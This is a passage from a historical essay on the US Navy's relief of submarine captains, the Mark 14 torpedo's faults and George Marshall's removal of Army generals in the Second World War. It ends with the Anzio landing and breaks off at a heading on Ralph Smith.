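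Morton's removal from command of *Dolphin* shows how easily superiors could misjudge a captain. Haines complained about the state of the submarine, not about caution, and he may have been right. But if Brown had not intervened, the complaint would have ended the submarine career of one of the two or three most successful American captains of the war.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

Most of these captains used the Mark 14, a steam-driven torpedo with a range of 4,500 yards at 46 knots. Its secret Mark 6 exploder was supposed to sense a ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead under the keel, where a ship had no armor. If that failed, a contact exploder was supposed to set off the warhead when the torpedo struck the hull. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, had destroyed a target with the magnetic exploder once, in 1926, and never repeated the test before the war.

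The Mark 14 had three separate faults, and each hid the next:

| Fault | What the captain saw | When the Navy dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than set | A well-aimed torpedo passed under the ship | The Bureau admitted it on 1 August 1942 |
| The magnetic exploder often fired too early | An explosion that looked like a hit, after which the ship sailed on | Admiral Nimitz ordered it switched off in the summer of 1943 |
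| The contact exploder jammed on a direct hit | A splash or a thud, and no explosion | Workshops at Pearl Harbor had a cure by the autumn of 1943 |

The depth fault lasted because the Navy's test recorder had the same error as the torpedo. The torpedo measured its depth by water pressure near its tail, where the flow of water past a moving torpedo lowers the pressure. It therefore registered too shallow a depth and dived. The recorder also sat at a point of low pressure, so it wrongly showed the torpedo running at the intended depth. Live torpedoes ran even deeper than practice ones because their warheads were heavier.

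According to a history of American torpedoes published by the Naval Submarine League, the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, found signs in October 1941 that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but did not tell the submarine commands. The Bureau informed Withers at the end of March 1942, but blamed the crews for most of the misses, reasoning that four feet would hardly matter against a large ship. In June Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in western Australia, bought a fishing net, hung it in deep water and had a submarine fire at it. According to HistoryNet, a torpedo set for 10 feet went through the net at 25. The Bureau objected to his method, and repeated the tests and admitted the error only after Admiral King intervened.

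Once the depth was corrected, captains began to notice the other two faults. Submariners thought one torpedo in ten exploded early, while the Bureau put it at one in fifty at most. The most convincing demonstration of the contact fault came on 24 July 1943, when Lieutenant Commander L. R. Daspit of *Tinosa* found a large, unescorted Japanese tanker. Two torpedoes that struck at a slant exploded and stopped the ship. Daspit then moved to the textbook position, about 875 yards off the ship's side, and fired nine more torpedoes into the motionless target, none of which exploded. He took his last torpedo home for inspection.

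Lockwood, who had by then taken over the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had men drop dummy torpedoes 90 feet onto steel plates. When a torpedo landed squarely, the exploder failed seven times out of ten. When the plate was at 45 degrees, it failed about half as often, and at a sharper angle it always worked. On a direct hit at 46 knots, the shock pressed the firing pin so hard against its guides that its spring could not drive it home, so well-aimed torpedoes were the most likely to fail.

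The Bureau was slow to accept any of this. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of its official history, Bureau officers trusted their past work too much, and reports from the fleet often contradicted one another. In mid-1943 the Pearl Harbor submarine command itself reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. Submarine captains came to believe that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The Bureau's doubts had some basis, because some captains reported hits with over 60 percent of their shots while others, in the same waters with the same equipment, reported under 10 percent, and a fault common to all the torpedoes cannot easily explain that gap.

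But part of the gap was probably false. Captains reported their own hits, and through a periscope a torpedo that exploded early looked like a hit. Captains also differed in whether they obeyed the Bureau. Edward Beach, who served in *Trigger*, wrote in American Heritage's *Culpable Negligence* that the more successful captains set their torpedoes to run much shallower than the orders allowed. They told one another about it over drinks but left it out of their patrol reports because they expected a reprimand. Tyrrell Jacobs of *Sargo* switched off his magnetic exploders on his first war patrol and got into considerable trouble for it, eighteen months before Nimitz ordered everyone to do the same. An obedient captain could therefore look worse than a disobedient one, and the reports that reached the Bureau understated the problem.

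Superiors reading a patrol report often could not tell whether the captain or the torpedo had failed. They could face the same difficulty with commanders who rely on AI. The Naval Submarine League essay quotes Vice Admiral Robert Rice, a successful wartime captain, who said "horrible torpedo performance" largely explained why the early captains did so little. Beach blamed both the torpedoes and the system of promotion. In his view, captains trained to be careful might have become bolder if their first attacks had succeeded, but they watched good shots fail, lost confidence and became more cautious. If he was right, some of the timidity was real, but the Navy's own equipment had helped to cause it.

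According to Beach, the Navy did not punish anyone for the torpedoes. Admiral William Blandy, head of the Bureau, sent Newport a harsh letter saying that the failure to test the design discredited both organizations. The German navy, which had found nearly the same faults in its own torpedoes, court-martialed and convicted four senior officers.

### What raised the number of sinkings

American submarines sank 180 Japanese ships in 1942, 335 in 1943 and 603 in 1944, by Holwitt's figures. In those years the Navy replaced many captains with younger men who had already been on war patrols. But much else changed at the same time. The torpedoes worked from about October 1943. Better radar let submarines find convoys at night and attack on the surface, and they began to hunt in groups. New submarines also kept arriving in the Pacific.

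How many ships a submarine sank also depended heavily on where it was sent. According to Benere, only 15 percent of patrols in 1942 went to the waters around Japan, the East China Sea and Formosa, but they accounted for 45 percent of the sinkings. On those figures, a patrol there sank more than four times as many ships as a patrol elsewhere. By 1943 half of all patrols went to Japanese home waters. In the first year, admirals had sent many captains to wait outside heavily defended harbors such as Truk and Palau, or to chase fast warships that codebreakers had located, and few of these captains sank anything. Some captains must have lost their commands partly because of where they had been sent.

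Cutter was almost certainly a better captain of *Seahorse* than McGregor, given how McGregor behaved, but the difference in sinkings exaggerates how much better. McGregor achieved little on his one patrol, while Cutter, who replaced him, sank five ships on his first and 19 in all. But McGregor had patrolled off Palau, and Cutter went to the East China Sea with torpedoes that the Navy had just repaired.

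Junge argues that the removals changed little. He compares the patrols on which captains made ten or more attacks. In 1942 there were three such patrols, and their 35 attacks sank 13 ships, a rate of 37 percent. In 1944 there were eleven, and their 120 attacks sank 65 ships, a rate of 54 percent. The captains in both groups were willing to attack, so timidity cannot explain the lower rate in 1942. Better equipment is the most likely reason for the improvement. Japanese naval leaders recalled that ships hit by American torpedoes suddenly began to sink more often toward the end of 1943.

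That comparison does not show that captains were unimportant, since bolder captains may be one reason there were eleven such patrols in 1944 and only three in 1942. To find out, Junge would need to compare submarines that changed captains with similar ones that did not, in the same waters and months, but he does not. He also notes that the Navy apparently removed no captain in the Atlantic for fruitless patrols, although only 5 of 114 patrols there sank a ship. That suggests superiors could make allowance for a lack of targets when it was obvious.

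The removals probably helped on individual submarines, such as *Wahoo*, but they explain only a small part of the rise in sinkings. The Navy would probably have sunk more ships in 1942 by keeping every captain and giving them all working torpedoes than it did by replacing 14 men for poor patrols. It is also hard to find evidence that fear of removal made the other captains bolder. Beach and Holwitt both gave much of the credit to Morton's example.

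By 1944 Brown was worried about overconfidence as well as caution. Cutter had succeeded so often that he had stopped taking Japanese escorts seriously, and after his fourth patrol in command Brown sent him home on leave and gave *Seahorse* to another officer. Cutter received a new submarine and no mark against his record. Shortly afterward the submarine *Harder* was lost on the sixth patrol of its captain, Samuel Dealey, whose former executive officer had seen him grow careless in the same way. Cutter resented losing *Seahorse*, but later decided that Brown had saved his life.

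## Marshall's removal of Army generals, 1939 to 1945

While the Navy was replacing submarine captains, the Army was removing generals under a policy that its chief of staff, George Marshall, had begun before the war. In *The Generals* (2012), Thomas Ricks, a journalist who covered the Pentagon for the Washington Post, argued that this policy helped the Army win and that the Army fought worse after abandoning it. His is the best-known modern case for removing commanders freely, and several historians and reviewers dispute it.

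### What Marshall learned under Pershing

Marshall went to France as a captain in the First World War and joined the staff of General John Pershing, who commanded the American army there. Pershing removed at least six division commanders, two corps commanders and some 1,400 lower-ranking officers from combat posts, according to Ricks's adaptation of his book for HistoryNet. A division is a force of many thousands that can fight on its own, and a corps is a group of divisions. Pershing often moved a general to a minor post and sent him home a little later.

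Carlson (2020), in *'The Marshall System' in World War II, Myth and Reality*, describes the boards at Blois, south of Paris, that dealt with officers whose superiors had rejected them. Officers at the front dreaded being sent there, or "blooeyed", as they called it. Marshall came to believe that this fear made officers carry out their orders with determination. Voltaire had joked about the same idea after Byng's execution, but the penalty Marshall had in mind was the loss of a command.

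Marshall called these removals "personal tragedies" but thought them unavoidable, because war demanded success "regardless of confusion, shortness of time and paucity of tools" (quoted in Wheeler 2010). A superior who applies that rule will sometimes remove a good officer who failed because he had too few shells or trained men.

### Retiring the older officers

When Marshall became chief of staff on 1 September 1939, the Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. It had no procedure for removing officers it had passed over for promotion, so they stayed on at the same rank. According to Kingseed (2009), many colonels were in their sixties. Marshall obtained a law that let a board of officers identify the unfit and let the secretary of war retire them. In the summer and fall of 1941 the Army forced out 195 regular officers, most of them lieutenant colonels, and 269 from the National Guard and the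 Reserve. Marshall estimated that at least 600 were forced out before the United States entered the war. Service newspapers accused him of throwing out the brains of the Army, and he later said he could hardly have replied that he was eliminating "considerable arteriosclerosis".

Most of the generals Marshall removed had no chance to be cautious in battle, and he objected mainly to their age. He believed that officers began to lose the qualities of a commander in their late forties and that very few kept them into their sixties. In a 1920 letter he listed the qualities he wanted in a leader: common sense, knowledge of the profession, physical strength, cheerfulness and optimism, energy, loyalty and determination. He thought pessimists, whom he called "calamity howlers", spread their pessimism to their units and had to be removed quickly.

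Marshall did not include boldness on the list. He distrusted the "very dashing action" because a commander who tried one usually stood to lose everything if it failed. He expected American officers to start any war with half-trained men and poor equipment, and he wanted generals who would keep attacking anyway.

Marshall did punish slowness in his own organization. When Brigadier General Charles Bundel told him that updating the Army's training manuals would take eighteen months, Marshall offered him three months, then four. Bundel insisted it could not be done, and Marshall relieved him. Marshall also retired a friend, a general who would not leave for Europe at once because his wife was away and their furniture was not yet packed.

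In August and September 1941 the Army held its largest exercises ever, in Louisiana and elsewhere. Ricks writes that only 11 of the 42 generals who led a division, a corps or an army in the Louisiana exercises went on to command in combat. He treats the exercises as a test Marshall used to weed out weak generals. But Christopher Gabel, the historian of these exercises, thinks Marshall had almost certainly chosen his main commanders beforehand. If Gabel is right, the figure of 11 reflects Marshall's earlier opinions of these men more than their performance in the exercises.

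### How generals lost their commands in the field

Once the fighting began, Marshall left most removals to the theater commanders, such as Dwight Eisenhower in the Mediterranean and later in northwestern Europe. They expected their subordinates to make removals in their own commands. Lesley McNair, who trained the Army's ground forces, believed that a superior who had verified a commander's shortcomings should relieve him as soon as possible, to give the replacement more time to learn before battle.

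Major General Ernest Dawley, for example, was removed from command of VI Corps after the landings at Salerno, Italy, went badly in September 1943. Mark Clark, the army commander, was slow to remove him. Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, quotes Eisenhower's outburst: "why in the hell doesn't he relieve Dawley?" Eisenhower then wrote to Marshall that Dawley was a "splendid character" but grew "extremely nervous and indecisive" in battle. He added that the Army had given professional officers wartime rank for wartime jobs, and should return them to their peacetime rank if they could not do those jobs. Because wartime promotions were temporary, a superior could take away a general's command and wartime rank without a trial or any finding of misconduct.

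Marshall also protected the system from politicians. When members of Congress protested his removal of the general commanding a National Guard division, he told them he would resign if the general stayed in command.

According to Ricks's count, as given in RealClearHistory's *The Decline of American Generals*, the Army removed 16 of the 155 generals who commanded divisions in the war, or about one in ten. It also removed at least five corps commanders. The Navy relieved a similar share of its submarine captains for poor patrols, but did so in about a year, while the Army's removal of division commanders took more than three. The other division commanders kept their posts, died, fell ill or moved on for other reasons.

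### Reasons for the removals

The count of 16 includes every kind of failure. The table sorts ten well-known removals by the reason that seems to have mattered most. Stilwell, who lost his post over politics, is included for comparison.

| General | Command lost | Main reason | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest Harding | 32nd Infantry Division, New Guinea, December 1942 | Slow progress | No further combat command |
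| Lloyd Fredendall | II Corps, Tunisia, March 1943 | Poor control of his units | Training command at home |
| Orlando Ward | 1st Armored Division, Tunisia, April 1943 | Caution | Another division |
| Albert Brown | 7th Infantry Division, Attu, May 1943 | Caution | Another division |
| Terry Allen | 1st Infantry Division, Sicily, August 1943 | Conflict with superiors, lax discipline, fatigue | Another division |
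| Ernest Dawley | VI Corps, Italy, September 1943 | Indecision under pressure | Lower rank |
| William McMahon | 8th Infantry Division, Normandy, July 1944 | Slow progress | Staff post in Italy |
| Joseph Stilwell | American forces in China, October 1944 | Conflict with Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader | Command of an army |
| John Wood | 4th Armored Division, France, December 1944 | Exhaustion, dispute over the use of tanks | Training post at home |
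| Alan Jones | 106th Infantry Division, Belgium, December 1944 | Loss of most of his division, failing health | No further combat command |

Four of the ten lost their commands for caution or slow progress, and the next section covers two more such generals, John Lucas and Ralph Smith. Historians have written most about the disputed removals, so these proportions may not hold for all 16 division commanders. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Relief from Command* (2011), a reading list with notes, mentions more removals but seldom gives the reasons for them.

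The categories also overlap. Holden, writing for the Warfare History Network, describes a meeting with Eisenhower at which Terry Allen mumbled short answers and complained of casualties. Allen was one of the most aggressive division commanders in the Army, but he seemed passive to Eisenhower. An aide noted that Allen had been up most of the night on duty. Kingseed attributes his removal to weakness as a disciplinarian and team player. More sleep might have changed Eisenhower's impression, but probably not the opinion of Omar Bradley, the corps commander who asked for the removal.

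None of the ten lost his post mainly for attacking too boldly. This supports the strong form of the claim about caution less than it seems to, because from 1943 the Army was nearly always attacking, usually with more guns, tanks and aircraft than the enemy. A division failed in these attacks by not reaching its objective on time, so its general was easy to describe as slow whatever had gone wrong. A rash division commander was also harder to identify, because the order to attack usually came from the corps or army above him.

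A general accused of caution could still be personally brave, as Ward was. In March 1943 George Patton thought Ward's tanks and infantry were taking too long to capture the hills beyond Maknassy, in Tunisia, and ordered Ward to lead the next assault in person. Ward did so and was wounded, but the attack failed. Patton removed him less than two weeks later.

### Fredendall after Kasserine Pass

Major General Lloyd Fredendall was one of the officers Marshall had picked for high command. In February 1943 he led the American corps in Tunisia from an underground headquarters that his engineers were blasting into a ravine about seventy miles behind the front. From there he gave Major General Orlando Ward, who commanded the 1st Armored Division, detailed orders that placed Ward's troops on hills too far apart to support one another. German tanks surrounded those hills on 14 February and broke through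 Kasserine Pass a few days later. The Americans lost some 6,000 men, about half of them missing, before the Germans turned back on 22 February.

Fredendall's fault was poor control of his units. He stayed too far back to see the ground, yet he took decisions away from the general who could see it. Eisenhower sent officers to question Fredendall's subordinates, who described him as inept. Patton took over the corps on 6 March.

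Wagstaff, a political scientist, uses a mathematical model to explain why Eisenhower asked only the subordinates. In the model, a superior wants to know which of his officers are incompetent, and they know more about one another than he does. After a battle he can question a senior field commander, the officers under that commander, or both. He then decides whom to remove, though each removal has a downside for him. An incompetent officer has a reason to blame a colleague to save himself, so if the superior asks everybody, he may get accusations that cancel out. When he suspects that at least one of them is incompetent, he learns more by questioning only one level of command. The American army had little combat experience in early 1943, and Eisenhower behaved as the model predicts.

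This method is weak because nobody examines the people who answer. Wagstaff finds no evidence that Eisenhower tried to assess Ward after Kasserine, though Ward had good reason to blame Fredendall and lost his own command the following month. Wagstaff tests the model on only four cases from the war, and he acknowledges that some conversations he assumes never happened may have been unrecorded telephone calls. Still, his account is a reminder that a superior often learns about a commander's failings from people with something to gain.

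Fredendall's removal came too late to affect the battle, but it probably helped later. Patton imposed discipline, visited the front constantly and stopped a German armored attack at El Guettar on 23 March. But by then the Germans in Tunisia were also fighting the British Eighth Army to the south and were running short of fuel and ammunition. Fredendall went home to train troops and received a third star.

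### Harding at Buna and Brown on Attu

Major General Forrest Harding had been Marshall's friend since they served together in China, and Marshall had put him in charge of the history and publications section at the Infantry School. In November 1942 Harding's 32nd Division, a National Guard unit, attacked the Japanese at Buna, on the north coast of New Guinea. His men were hungry, many had malaria, and they had no tanks and very little artillery to use against coconut-log bunkers. They gained almost no ground in two weeks.

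MacArthur, who commanded the theater from across the island's mountains, had heard from staff officers that the Americans were not fighting. On 30 November he sent for Lieutenant General Robert Eichelberger and told him to remove officers who would not fight, and to take Buna or not come back alive. Eichelberger, who had been at West Point with Harding, visited the front on 2 December and found units mixed together and men without hot food. He relieved Harding the same day, along with the two officers leading the attacks.

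Eichelberger then delayed his attack to untangle the units and feed the men. His first big assault, on 5 December, failed almost everywhere, much as Harding's had. The Americans made progress after fresh troops and Australian-crewed tanks arrived in mid-December, taking Buna village on 14 December and the rest of the position at the start of January. With the same tanks and fresh troops, Harding would probably have taken Buna too, though perhaps more slowly, since Eichelberger was better at getting officers to the front and supplies forward. MacArthur had judged Harding's division without seeing it, and the removal seems mostly to have punished Harding for bad circumstances.

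Major General Albert Brown's division landed on 11 May 1943 on Attu, an island off Alaska that the Japanese had occupied. His superiors expected to take the island within days, but by 16 May the division was stuck in mud and fog below the mountain passes, and Brown was asking for reinforcements. Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, who commanded the operation, removed him. Within two days the Japanese had abandoned the pass that separated Brown's two forces, and the forces met. The new commander, Eugene Landrum, had hardly had time to change anything, so the retreat must have been mostly the result of fighting under Brown. Landrum finished the campaign by the end of the month. A year later in Normandy, he replaced another division commander who had been removed, and he soon lost that command too.

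### Second chances

A removed general could return to combat. Ricks names five who later led another division: Ward, Allen, Brown, Frederick Irving, and Leroy Watson, who had been removed from command of the 3rd Armored Division in Normandy. If all five were among the 16, almost one in three got a second chance, a similar share to the submarine captains removed for poor patrols. According to *The Generals*, a review of Ricks's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Marshall's Army often relieved senior officers "without prejudice", meaning the removal did not count against them, and gave them other work before trying them again.

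Some of the generals who returned were demoted first. Watson became a colonel, then a brigadier general in another division, before commanding a division again. McMahon also became a colonel, and had regained one star as a staff officer by the end of the war. Allen's second division, the 104th, fought well, which casts doubt on the decision to take the 1st away from him. Generals who lost a corps fared worse, and neither Dawley nor Fredendall led troops in battle again.

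Because removed generals could get second chances, superiors could remove a general they were unsure about without necessarily ending his career. Generals also had less reason to let fear of removal determine how they fought.

*Rulers and Generals* models the second effect mathematically. In the model, political leaders judge a general's competence by the results of his battles and may remove him. When generals expect severe punishment as well as removal, some ignore what they know about whether it is a good moment to attack. This is probably because a frightened general chooses whatever will look best to his superiors, even if his own information points the other way. If this is right, generals use their judgment more when the penalty is mild than when it is harsh. Byng's execution might then have taught captains to fight when they should have waited.

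The model assumes that generals know how severe the penalty will be. An American general in 1943 could not know whether, if removed, he would get another division, as Allen did, or a desk job, as Harding did.

### Whether the removals produced better generals

Ricks argues that removals got rid of incompetent men and opened posts for younger officers who would otherwise have waited years. Eisenhower was a lieutenant colonel a year before the war began in Europe and commanded millions of men by 1944. Ricks also thinks the prospect of rapid promotion, combined with the threat of dismissal, "encouraged prudent risk taking". He quotes Wade Markel, a retired officer who studied the Army's personnel policy, as concluding that under this pressure "the capable found a way to succeed."

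A study by Wagstaff and Dan Reiter supports part of this. It covered every American infantry, armored and airborne division in North Africa, the Mediterranean and western Europe, and found that the Army did remove division commanders for poor performance, so removals were not mainly arbitrary. It is harder to tell whether the removals improved the divisions. Superiors usually removed a general just after a bad battle, often his division's first. An inexperienced division tends to improve with experience under any commander, so its next battle would probably have gone better even if its general had stayed.

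The Claremont Review of Books reviewer's main objection to *The Generals* is that Ricks treats the removals as the cause of success but offers "scant evidence" for it, and no figures showing that the Army removed a larger proportion of commanders in the Second World War than it did later. The reviewer adds that even Ricks's best examples fit poorly. Eisenhower did not rise because somebody removed a particular general above him, and Patton's superiors kept him because they needed him, despite behavior that would have ended most officers' careers. The reviewer is right about causation but too dismissive of Eisenhower's case, since Marshall could hardly have promoted him past hundreds of senior officers without first removing many of them.

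Carlson's dissertation examines six commanders he considers failures, and he objects that the Army applied the system unevenly. It removed two corps commanders, Fredendall and Lucas, but kept Clark, Bradley and Courtney Hodges, who commanded armies or groups of armies. The sixth, Simon Bolivar Buckner, died in action on Okinawa. Carlson thinks the three who kept their commands made decisions that led to deaths and prolonged the war, and that their personal connections did much to protect them.

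Two of the three who kept their posts had pressed attacks that failed or lost too many men. In January 1944 Clark sent a division across the Rapido River, in Italy, and it lost more than 1,600 men in two days for no gain. Hodges kept attacking in the Hürtgen Forest, on the German border, for months. But Bradley's best-known mistake was stopping his troops before they closed a trap around the Germans near Falaise, in Normandy, in August 1944. The three cases suggest that an army commander could keep his post whether he attacked too much or too little.

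Friendship may not fully explain why Clark kept his command. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that a superior should not remove a combat commander lightly, because the troops might think they had failed, and removing a higher commander would affect more troops. Wagstaff doubts that Clark and Eisenhower were especially close. He thinks Clark kept his command because Eisenhower listened to officers at several levels, which let Clark blame his subordinates, several of whom lost their posts. Marshall also made mistakes that did not involve favoritism. According to Kingseed, he delayed James Van Fleet's promotion because he had confused Van Fleet, an excellent officer, with a weaker one whose name sounded similar.

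Other critics thought the Army removed too many generals. General James Gavin, who led the 82nd Airborne Division, believed that by the end Eisenhower had run out of good commanders. Ricks discusses this complaint in a chapter that Weapons and Warfare reposted as *The Marshall system and the new model American general*. Gavin objected to removing generals whose divisions were in their first battle, but he did not oppose removal in general. On 7 June 1944, in Normandy, he ordered a battalion to attack along a causeway and replaced its commander on the spot when the man said he did not feel well. Patton, in a diary entry quoted by The Washington Times (2012), also thought Bradley and J. Lawton Collins, a corps commander, "too prone to cut off heads", and feared that division commanders would lose confidence. Martin Blumenson, one of the Army's official historians, concluded in 1971 that most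 of the removals were unwarranted.

Ricks replies that these critics ignore the harm done by keeping a failing general. Removals also made room for new men, including Gavin. The 1st Division did not suffer from losing Allen, and Ricks thinks Maurice Rose was clearly better than Watson at leading the 3rd Armored. This is persuasive about individual generals, but it does not address Gavin's narrower point about first battles, when a superior has the least evidence about a commander and the division is most likely to improve without a change of commander.

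Ricks himself provides the evidence that fits worst with the theory that fear makes commanders bold. The Army removed generals for slowness, yet those who rose under Marshall's system were mostly careful men. The historian Russell Weigley described American generals in Europe as "addicted to playing it safe", and Blumenson called them "prudent rather than daring". Patton wished that Bradley had "a little daring". Gavin thought the war could have ended months earlier, with fewer losses, if the generals had taken more chances.

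Ricks blames the generals' caution on how they were chosen. Marshall, Eisenhower and Bradley promoted cooperative men with small egos, and Ricks thinks that in less skilled hands than Marshall's, this system produced bland, risk-averse leaders. The caution may also have been sensible. Bradley had twenty times as many tanks as the Germans facing him, and a general who is almost certain to win in the end has little reason to gamble. Removal may also have encouraged a particular kind of caution. A division commander who feared for his job had to show progress every day, which he could do by advancing a mile on a broad front with plenty of artillery. A daring maneuver might have achieved more, but it might also have failed visibly.

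### The decline of removals after 1945

Removals for performance in battle continued in the Korean War. When Matthew Ridgway took over the discouraged Eighth Army at the end of 1950, he replaced many officers he thought had failed to lead. But Wagstaff writes that MacArthur had protected generals in his own circle, such as Edward Almond, whom Ridgway's predecessor, Walton Walker, could not remove. In Vietnam, Major General William DePuy dismissed so many subordinates that soldiers called it "getting Depuyed". The Wilson Quarterly's *Failure to Lead* reports that his superiors warned him he was damaging both the Army and his own career.

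The Wilson Quarterly, summarizing Ricks, attributes the decline in removals partly to the Army's growth into a large bureaucracy that had to compete with the other services. In the Second World War, a removal showed that the system worked. After Korea, officers increasingly saw one as an admission that the Army had promoted the wrong man, which embarrassed an institution defending its budget. Superiors who would not remove a weak commander supervised him more closely instead. In Vietnam, several layers of senior officers circling in helicopters radioed conflicting advice to company commanders in combat.

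Short tours probably also made removal less necessary, because a superior can put up with a mediocre commander who will leave in a few months. Strategic Studies Quarterly suggests that Marshall had more generals to choose from. It was also harder to tell which commanders were failing in wars without a clear front line or an agreed idea of victory. At Buna anyone could see that the Americans had not taken the village, but a general in Vietnam or Iraq could report progress for a year and no one could prove him wrong.

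Some writers dispute the decline. Wagstaff finds that American leaders in Vietnam assessed their subordinates effectively, and he disputes that the Army has grown steadily more reluctant to remove people. The Claremont Review of Books points out that more theater commanders lost their posts in later wars than in the Second World War, and complains that Ricks discounts removals that came too slowly for his taste. The two sides are partly counting different things. Ricks means generals whom other generals removed for failing in battle. Presidents or defense secretaries made many of the later removals, often after a public quarrel or a scandal, and others looked like routine rotation.

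By Ricks's measure, the change is large. The United States fought in Iraq for eight years after 2003, and the most senior officer it relieved there was a colonel, Joe Dowdy. According to the Wilson Quarterly, officers of this period learned that mediocre results would probably not hurt their careers, but a mistake might end them. For most officers, then, the peacetime rule still applied in war. Dowdy was an exception, relieved because his general thought he was moving too slowly.

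## Three officers removed for moving too slowly: Lucas, Ralph Smith and Dowdy

American commanders removed John Lucas, Ralph Smith and Dowdy after complaining that they were slow. Lucas, who led the landing at Anzio in Italy, waited a week before he attacked inland. Smith's Army division, on the Pacific island of Saipan, started one attack an hour or two late and then gained little ground for two days. Sixty years later, Dowdy's regiment halted for over a day outside one Iraqi town and fought for most of a day near another.

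### Lucas's orders at Anzio

By the end of 1943 the Allies had stalled in the mountains south of Rome, and they looked for a way to land troops behind the German line. Anzio, thirty-five miles south of the city, had good beaches. Twenty miles inland, the Alban Hills stood between the two highways that carried supplies to the German front.

According to Blumenson's *General Lucas at Anzio*, the first plan was for a small landing, which Mark Clark's Fifth Army would launch once it was close enough to join up with the landing force within a week. At Christmas, Winston Churchill and Harold Alexander, the British general in charge of the ground forces in Italy, decided to send a larger force regardless of how far away Clark's army was. It was then about sixty miles from Anzio.

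Alexander wanted the landing force to cut the German supply routes near the Alban Hills. Clark's order to Lucas, whose VI Corps would make the landing, was less definite. It told him to seize and secure a beachhead, the area of shore an invading force holds, and then to "advance on" the hills, which could mean going toward them or all the way to them. Clark chose the vague wording on purpose. His operations officer delivered the order by hand on 12 January 1944 and explained that securing the beachhead was Lucas's main task. Lucas could advance to the hills if he saw a chance, but Clark's staff doubted that he could reach them and still protect his port.

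Lucas had little faith in the operation. Worn out by months of mountain fighting, he wrote in his diary on his fifty-fourth birthday that he felt every year of his age. In the final rehearsal the American division lost ten howitzers and some forty amphibious trucks in the sea. The plan reminded him of Gallipoli, the failed landing in Turkey that Churchill had promoted in 1915. He expected his superiors to put him ashore with too few men and get him into serious trouble, and he wrote, "Then, who will take the blame."

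The planners also cancelled a parachute landing about ten miles north of Anzio, which would have required Lucas to push inland to reach the regiment. The British feared shooting the Americans by mistake, and the Navy feared hitting them with its guns, so the paratroopers came ashore by boat instead.

### The first week ashore

The landing on 22 January surprised the Germans completely. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, their commander in Italy, had kept two divisions near Rome to meet such a landing, but had sent them south a few days earlier to stop Clark's attacks on the main front. Lucas had almost 50,000 men in his assault force and met practically no resistance. The table compares what the Germans did in the following week with what happened on the Allied side.

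| Date | Germans | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Kesselring sends nearby troops to block the roads inland and calls for divisions from Italy, France and the Balkans | Alexander and Clark visit the beachhead and seem satisfied |
| 23 January | Kesselring decides in the evening that no large Allied advance is imminent | No major action |
| 24 January | German commanders consider the danger of a breakthrough over | Patrols and artillery fire |
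| 25 January | An army headquarters takes over and starts to plan a counterattack | Alexander calls the operation "a splendid piece of work" |
| 27 January | More units arrive | Alexander tells Clark that Lucas is moving too slowly |
| 29 January | Troops from at least four divisions hold the line | Lucas attacks that night |

Kesselring judged at the time that he could not have stopped an attack on 23 or 24 January. The delay that mattered therefore lasted about two days, although Lucas waited a week.

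He spent that week bringing in troops, guns and supplies. Lucas believed the Germans could reinforce by land faster than he could by sea. Lincoln had made the same argument to McClellan at Yorktown as a reason to attack at once, but Lucas took it as a reason to secure his port first, because his corps could not survive without it. Clark also urged caution when he left Lucas on the first day, telling him, "Don't stick your neck out, Johnny. I did at Salerno and got into trouble." Clark had nearly lost his beachhead at Salerno four months earlier.

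When Lucas did attack, he lost two battalions of Rangers, about 800 men, near the town of Cisterna, where the Germans were much stronger than he expected. His other troops came closer to breaking through than the Allies knew. The Germans used up all their reserves, including those they were saving for their counterattack. Allied intelligence officers had identified pieces of many divisions and assumed that each division was there in full, but fewer than 90,000 Germans faced about 100,000 Allied troops.

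On 1 February Alexander and Clark agreed that VI Corps should go on the defensive. The Germans attacked on 16 February and failed to drive it into the sea. On 22 February, a month after the landing, Clark replaced Lucas with Lucian Truscott, who had led the American division in the assault.

### Whether Lucas should have gone inland

The best evidence for Lucas's critics came from the Germans. Kesselring's chief of staff wrote that the road to Rome was open and that "an audacious flying column could have penetrated to the city". The German army on the southern front also thought the Allies could have had a major success by cutting quickly across its supply lines. Alexander said in 1949 that a more aggressive commander would have sent perhaps a regiment to the hills, and that the shock might have demoralized the Germans enough for the Allies to keep both the hills and a corridor back to Anzio.

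Most of the senior Americans disagreed. Clark thought Lucas could have taken the hills but that the Germans would then have cut his corps to pieces. Marshall agreed, because every mile of advance added seven or more miles to the perimeter that Lucas had to defend. The beachhead was nearly ten miles deep by 25 January, and by Marshall's rule, advancing another ten miles to the hills would have added at least seventy miles of front. Sassman (1999), in *Operation SHINGLE and Major General John P. Lucas*, also agreed and considered the attacks on Lucas's military skill unjustified.

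The Germans who thought a raid could reach Rome did not have to work out how the raiders would get back. Kesselring found troops for Anzio while holding his southern front, so one regiment in the hills probably would not have panicked him. Alexander's idea was a bluff that depended on the Germans overestimating the size of the force.

Clark also made a more modest criticism that is harder to answer. He thought Lucas should have seized Cisterna and Campoleone, two towns on the way to the hills, with a strong probing attack at the start. Lucas had the means to do this without leaving his port exposed. When he attacked toward both towns a week later, he took neither and lost the Rangers at Cisterna. He was probably right not to advance to the hills, but he probably should have tried to take the towns at the start.

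Lucas may not have been removed for slowness, despite his reputation. Blumenson found that Clark thought him worn out, Alexander thought him exhausted and defeated, and Jacob Devers, the deputy commander in the Mediterranean, thought him tired. Clark relieved Lucas without prejudice and said he had given in to pressure from Alexander and Devers. But Alexander had complained of slowness on 27 January, Lucas recorded two days later that Clark wished he had been more aggressive on the first day, and Devers told him on 16 February that he should have gone straight for the German supply lines. Fatigue was also a convenient explanation for Alexander and Clark, who had both visited the beach on the first day and approved of what they saw. Lucas pointed out that they could have changed his orders at any time.

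None of the Allied commanders had better information than Lucas at the time. Alexander's intelligence officers were too hopeful, Clark's were too gloomy, and nobody realized for two days that the way inland was nearly empty. Truscott, who replaced Lucas, did not move any faster. VI Corps stayed in the beachhead until late May, and by then the Allies had built up a much larger force. Truscott's appointment may have helped the defense, since he was fresher and his superiors trusted him, but it did not recover the time they blamed Lucas for losing.

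### Ralph Smith and the attack into Death Valley

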